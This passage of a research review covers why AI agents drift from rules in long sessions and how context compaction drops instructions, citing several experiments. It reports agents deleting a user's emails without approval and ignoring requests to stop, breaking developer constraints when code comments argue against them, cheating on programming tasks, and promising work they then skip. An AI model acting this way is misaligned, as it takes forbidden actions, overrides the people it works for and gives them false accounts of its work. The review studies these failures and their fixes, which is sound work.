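An agent may drift from a rule because the rule, though still in the model's context, influences its actions less as the run goes on, or because compaction left the rule out of the summary. In the second case, better wording helps only if it gets the rule into the summary.

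### One comment in 1,650 sessions

The most detailed measurement is McMillan's test of whether Claude Code would mark each function with the comment `// @tracked`. McMillan designed the study to test four features of the rules file and used Sonnet 4.6 for the main comparisons.

| Feature | Versions tested | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
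| Position of the rule | Five places from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | One, two, four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule in a second file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

McMillan detected no effect from file length, contradiction, position or number of files. For length and contradiction, a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by factors of about 10 and 19 respectively. The evidence on position and number of files is weaker, because the study could have missed effects smaller than about six percentage points. McMillan did not test files longer than 500 lines.

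McMillan had not planned to study the largest effect, which was that the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each further function the agent wrote. If the decline were steady, fifteen further functions would reduce a compliance rate of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) to about 79% (odds of 9 × 0.944^15, or about 3.8 to 1).

The decline was uneven. In about two-thirds of the sessions with the rule, the agent left the comment off at least one function, and in half of those sessions it first did so by the fourth function. After the first omission, agents still marked 55% of the remaining functions. Some of the early omissions may have occurred because the agent never properly took up the rule, rather than because it gradually drifted from it.

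The pattern also depended on the task. Only three of the five tasks produced enough functions to show a trend. The odds of compliance fell by about 17% per function when the agent built an analytics page and by 4.5% when it changed a sidebar. When it added a login system, compliance dropped early and then recovered, with no overall decline.

Compliance also depended on the kind of code. On the analytics page, it fell in component files from 98% in the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards, but stayed high throughout in files that defined whole pages or layouts. If an agent writes different kinds of code at different stages, average compliance can therefore rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with the length of the session.

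McMillan noticed the decline while examining the results and says it needs independent replication. The decline was far too large to be chance in this data, and it went in the same direction with Opus 4.6 and in a second, larger project. But each session had only one user message, the opening request. The study can't show what happens over days of conversation or after compaction.

The agent marked 72.0% of functions in sessions where it explicitly acknowledged the instruction and 62.8% in the others, so it did not always follow the rule even when it had mentioned it.

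### Constraints that oppose a model's values

A marker comment is unlikely to conflict with the model's values. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested constraints that put one value above another. The pairs were privacy and the usefulness of data, security and convenience, and security and efficiency. One constraint required the agent to write account passwords directly into the code to make testing easier.

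Each agent received twelve coding requests in a row, in random order so that the harder ones did not always come last. The constraint was in AGENTS.md, which the harness placed in the system prompt. Saebo and colleagues tested each pair of values in both directions, with and without code comments that argued against the constraint. They ran each combination ten times with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1.

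GPT-5 mini drifted furthest. When the system prompt favoured efficiency and the comments argued for security, its violation rate rose to 100% by the ninth request. When the constraint favoured useful data over privacy, the model never broke it without the comments but almost always did with them. Haiku 4.5 rarely broke any constraint without the comments, but when they were present it often broke two of the constraints that opposed privacy or security.

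With the values reversed, these two models mostly kept to their constraints. Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents more readily abandon a constraint that opposes a value they already hold. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception. It drifted little in most conditions, but comments arguing for more useful data led it to stop protecting users' privacy.

Many of these violations made the software safer, so some developers would welcome them. But a developer with a legitimate reason for the constraint would still have lost control over what the agent chose. The result also matters for ordinary rules files, because a project's old comments and documents may contain arguments against the developer's current rules.

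The rise over time is harder to interpret than the effect of the comments, because an agent that had reached the ninth request had both worked for longer and read more arguments against its constraint. Without the comments, violations increased mainly under the constraint favouring convenience. A language model checking for deliberate violations found none there, so those cases may have been mistakes. The experiment also used small models, small projects and rather artificial constraints.

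The approach grew out of *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025). In that study, agents managed a simulated share portfolio with a goal such as reducing carbon emissions, while emails and news articles encouraged them to pursue profit instead. The researchers measured drift by how much smaller a share of the budget the agents put into investments matching the goal than in a run without such pressure.

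All four models drifted when the system prompt just stated the goal. A stronger prompt, which told the agent that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other goal, nearly eliminated the drift. Wording can therefore reduce drift in some situations.

The stronger prompt did not prevent drift when the agent had to change course. In another version, the agent first pursued profit for a set period, supposedly as a step towards reducing emissions, and then had to return to its original goal. Agents generally drifted more after longer profit periods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the steadiest model, never bought the wrong shares in 240 of these runs, but after the longest period it often failed to sell shares it should no longer have held. All four models tested are now old.

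### Separating the possible causes

Long runs differ from short ones in several ways, so a fall in compliance could have several causes. An experiment can separate them by changing only one feature of the run.

| Possible cause | How to isolate it |
|---|---|
| Distance from the rule | Put meaningless text between the rule and the action |
| Competing text | Change what the intervening text says but keep its length similar |
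| Imitation of earlier behaviour | Change the record of what the agent did |
| A summary without the rule | Remove the rule from a summary, or put it back |
| Loss of ability | Lengthen a task that has no separate rule to break |

Distance from the rule does not by itself explain much of the drift that Arike and colleagues found. They replaced the profit period with one long message that repeated a single token, which kept the rule just as far away but removed the events in between. Drift was much lower than after a real profit period in almost every case, and it increased only slightly with the length of the message.

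The comments in Saebo and colleagues' experiment changed behaviour, but they also added text. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) controlled for the added length. Agents read a policy file with eight formatting rules, then investigated a software fault. Some also received about 10,000 tokens of text describing 20 cloud-computing tools, while others received neutral tool descriptions of similar length.

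For the two models that received both sets of descriptions, the content of the cloud descriptions accounted for 62–100% of the extra rule-breaking. The neutral descriptions were somewhat longer, so length cannot explain the difference. Material that resembles real work may interfere with rule-following more than filler does, though Gamage tested only one kind of each.

Gamage also found that models obeyed prohibitions less often as runs went on but kept following requirements. With the cloud tools present, Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of replies at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included a required incident number every time. Three of the four models with detailed results showed this pattern, while Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules. None of these four models received the neutral descriptions, so the cause of the pattern is uncertain.

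A required phrase may be easier to keep up because every earlier reply gives the model an example to copy, while a reply without bullet points gives it less to imitate. But agents do not always keep to requirements, and in McMillan's study they often left out the required comment. A ban on bullet points may also be harder to keep to than a fixed phrase because it goes against a strong formatting habit.

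Arike and colleagues tested whether agents drift because they imitate their own earlier replies. They replaced the agent's messages and tool results from the period when it was pursuing profit with random text, but kept the user's messages. The more meaningless replies the history contained, the worse the agents did afterwards. Performance also tended to fall more in models that had drifted more in the original experiment, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

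Two further tests fit the same explanation. When the researchers cleared the conversation but left the portfolio unchanged, drift no longer increased with the length of the profit period, so the history in the context mattered more than the complexity of the portfolio. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued from a history written by GPT-4o mini, it made some wrong purchases, which it had never done after its own history.

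These experiments concern imitation of earlier behaviour in general. The agent was following instructions during the profit period, so its purchases then were not lapses. Researchers could test whether one lapse leads to another by adding a violation to an agent's history, or correcting one, while keeping the rest the same, and comparing the agent's next action. In McMillan's study, agents marked only 55% of functions after their first omission. They may have been imitating that omission, or the sessions with omissions may have been harder.

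**Loss of ability.** A model can also get worse at a task as the number of steps grows. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, asked agents to follow a hidden chain in which each step revealed the next. GPT-4o mini always succeeded with two or four steps, but its success rate fell to 20% with eight and 7% with sixteen. The task had no separate rule to break, so drift away from a rule cannot explain these failures.

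In Mittal's other tasks, such as keeping track of account balances, shortening the model's history while keeping the number of steps the same made the decline steeper. Mittal concludes that the number of steps matters more than the length of the context. But the shortened history may also have removed information the model needed, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of context length. The models tested are old or small, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current agents, which can work for hours.

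Forgetting the rule does not seem to explain most failures in long dialogues. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models a lasting rule and continued the conversation for up to 12 turns. They then made two copies of the conversation, giving the model an ordinary request that the rule covered in one and asking it to state the rule in the other. When models failed to apply the rule, they could still state it 88.6% of the time.

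The average success rate fell only slightly as the conversations got longer, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12. The differences between models were much larger. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 62.4% and dropped 10 points between the first and last measurements. These were short conversations without tools, and answers that obeyed the rule but did not properly address the request also counted as failures. Still, asking an agent to repeat its rules is a poor test of whether it will follow them.

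### When a summary loses the instruction

Compaction can remove a rule completely. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described such a case with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Yue had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete but to take no action without approval, and it then started clearing the inbox.

Yue wrote in a post that Willison quotes that the agent "lost my original instruction" during compaction, when its earlier context was summarised. The same approach had worked in a small test inbox, but the real one was large enough to trigger a summary. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes this explanation to Yue and describes the agent as attempting to delete emails.

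The cause is not completely settled. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she found in the agent's files, but may have missed one. The agent also carried on after several messages telling it to stop, which a summary that lost the original instruction cannot explain.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on the incident. An agent using the open model gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox and had been instructed not to act until told to. After about 100,000 tokens, the harness summarised the conversation, and a scripted user asked the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions.

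The agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails without approval in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the instruction (about 37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%).

Summaries that drop a rule may differ in other ways, so this comparison alone does not prove that the missing instruction caused the deletions. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested the cause more directly by editing a summary. GLM-5.1 violated a policy in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when Chen put the policy back into the same summary or when the model had the full conversation.

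Chen's main experiment tested seven models on nine tasks in which a policy forbade an action, such as emailing a document outside the company. No model violated a policy when the full conversation was in its context. After compaction, the average violation rate was 30%, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5. With no policy, the models took the same actions in 47% of runs, so compaction removed much of the policy's benefit.

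The model that wrote the summary affected the violation rate more than the model that acted on it. In a smaller test, agents using GLM's summaries violated policies in 7–13% of runs, compared with 33–93% for agents using summaries by DeepSeek or Claude Sonnet 4.6. GLM broke the rules in 53% of runs when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries. A harness that saves money by using a different model to write summaries could therefore make a normally compliant agent less reliable.

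Chen deliberately set a tight limit on the length of the summaries, and more policies survived when it was looser. With a limit of 300 words rather than 15, 88% of the policies survived instead of 23%, and the violation rate was 7% instead of 28%. Losing a policy also mattered less when it agreed with the models' safety training, such as protecting personal data, because the models usually refused the forbidden request anyway. Losing rules specific to one company mattered most.

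### How many rules survive compaction

Wang and colleagues also measured how often summaries kept a rule. Across several summarising methods and kinds of conversation, the summaries kept only 17% of the rules on average. They kept rules about how to do the work least often. Marking a rule as important helped, but in one typical comparison it raised the share kept only from 9.1% to 22.0%.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem in ordinary coding sessions. The researchers inserted rules into very long conversations, some of them assembled from many separate ones, so a summariser could easily have treated a rule as a leftover from an earlier subject. Most of the summarising models were also small or open. Even so, no method kept more than 28.6% of the rules that occurred naturally in coding tasks.

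Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions in which the user had given instructions before a compaction, when a summary replaces earlier conversation. The next summary kept 81% of the 269 instructions they identified. It lost 6.2% of the descriptions of what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Behavioural codes consist mainly of the last two kinds of instruction.

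The difference makes sense because an agent can often recover a product requirement by reading the files it has already written, whereas an instruction to ask before deleting something may exist only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. Their summarising prompt asked for constraints that should persist, but models still omitted them.

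The researchers then tracked three rules against cheating through long programming tasks. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth was missing 1.93, so about 36% of the rules remained. If every summary had the same independent chance of keeping each surviving rule, losing about 31% each time would have left fewer than 3% after ten. Some models or runs must therefore have kept the rules much better than others.

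The models differed widely. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6's omitted 0.51. These differences make the average trend over a run less reliable, because models that compact more often contribute more of the later summaries.

Task scores gave little sign of the lost rules. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each did about as well when the harness compacted their context often as when it did so rarely, so a developer who checked only task completion could conclude that compaction was harmless. The lost rules did not explain when agents started to cheat, because cheating in these runs began before the first compaction.

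It therefore matters where a developer writes a rule. In another of Chen's tests, compaction did not increase violations when the policy was in the system message, which the harness kept intact. It raised violations by 50 percentage points when the policy was a user instruction, 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory and 33 when it came from a tool. Line 4 of the invented code, "Ask before deleting anything", should survive compaction in a system prompt, while Yue's very similar instruction in the conversation apparently did not. A rules file can also survive if the harness keeps or reloads it.

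### Restating rules during a run

The obvious remedy is to repeat the rule. In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction cut the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 in 100 to 13 in 100. The summaries and mailboxes were the same in both conditions, so the repeated instruction very probably caused the improvement.

Chen got a better result by having the harness insert the policy after every compaction. Violations fell to zero in all seven models, and each insertion added about 47 tokens. The two studies used different models and tasks, so several things could explain the gap. In at least one of Wang and colleagues' sessions, the summary had changed a request for suggestions into a plan to delete emails. An agent could find it hard to reconcile the repeated rule with a summary that described the forbidden action as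 its task.

A harness can restore a rule only if it has saved it. Wang and colleagues used a small language model to read each user message and copy any lasting instructions into a separate list, which the harness added to every summary. The list captured 90–95% of the rules. When the researchers asked a model to choose between an action that obeyed a rule and one that broke it, the model chose the obedient action 93–96% of the time with the list, compared with about 54% with the summary alone. Guessing would score 50%, so the summaries alone preserved very little of the rules' effect.

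Restating a rule can help even when the original is still in the context. Zhu and Yuan report gains of up to 24.4 percentage points from keeping a structured record of the rules in the model's context, for rules that did not change during the conversation. Gamage reports that repeating the rules restored compliance if it had not already fallen too far. The 24.4-point gain is the largest in a set of tests, not the typical one, and a model that already follows a rule nearly every time has little room to improve.

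*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), written by the builders of a coding agent, describes failures such as an agent that stops running tests after its edits although the system prompt still requires it. The builders' harness adds short reminders during the run, because repeating the whole system prompt every few turns would waste tokens on rules the agent doesn't need at that moment.

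The builders found that agents followed these reminders noticeably more often when the reminders came as user messages rather than system messages, but they give no figures. This is somewhat surprising, since OpenAI's interface gives system messages more weight when the two conflict. A reminder that repeats an existing rule creates no such conflict, so how well a message attracts the model's attention may matter more here than its formal authority.

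Reminders can have side effects, such as the needless requests for permission that OpenAI warned about with GPT-5.6, so it makes sense to trigger a reminder after a particular event, such as an edit that isn't followed by a test run. For a serious risk such as deleting data, a developer can require approval in software, which works even if the rule is no longer in the model's context.

### What is known about the newest models

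Anthropic says this problem has become smaller. It reports in its prompting guide that Fable 5 completes work lasting several days with "strong instruction retention across long, complex tasks". Its *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* adds that earlier models "may have lost track over long stretches and needed reminding". Anthropic gives no compliance rates, task lengths or compaction counts for either statement.

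The claim is plausible. Opus 4.6 already kept far more rules in its summaries than the two OpenAI models that Salle and colleagues tested, though all three are now several generations old. Some older models also showed almost no drift, including Gemma 4 31B in Gamage's tests. But late in long sessions, Fable 5 still occasionally promises to do something and then ends its turn without doing it, so the length of a run can affect its behaviour.

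None of the drift and compaction studies above tested Fable 5 or a GPT-6 model. The newest models in the compaction studies included Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. McMillan tested Opus 4.7, which marked about 82% of functions when it wrote code. It also seemed to decline more steeply within sessions, but the software versions differed, so neither result is good evidence about the model itself.

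The closest independent evidence on the Claude 5 generation comes from Tsuchida and colleagues' test of the same marker rule, in which a single omission made a run count as a failure. Opus 5 complied in 78.0% of runs, which it could hardly have done if it usually stopped following the rule partway through. But one result per run does not show when the omissions occurred, and the test did not examine compaction.

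Developers can collect the missing evidence from their own agents. They could add a harmless marker rule like McMillan's, record compliance at each step, and compare the steps just before and after every compaction. They would need to test more important instructions separately, in a copy of the system where a forbidden deletion does no damage.
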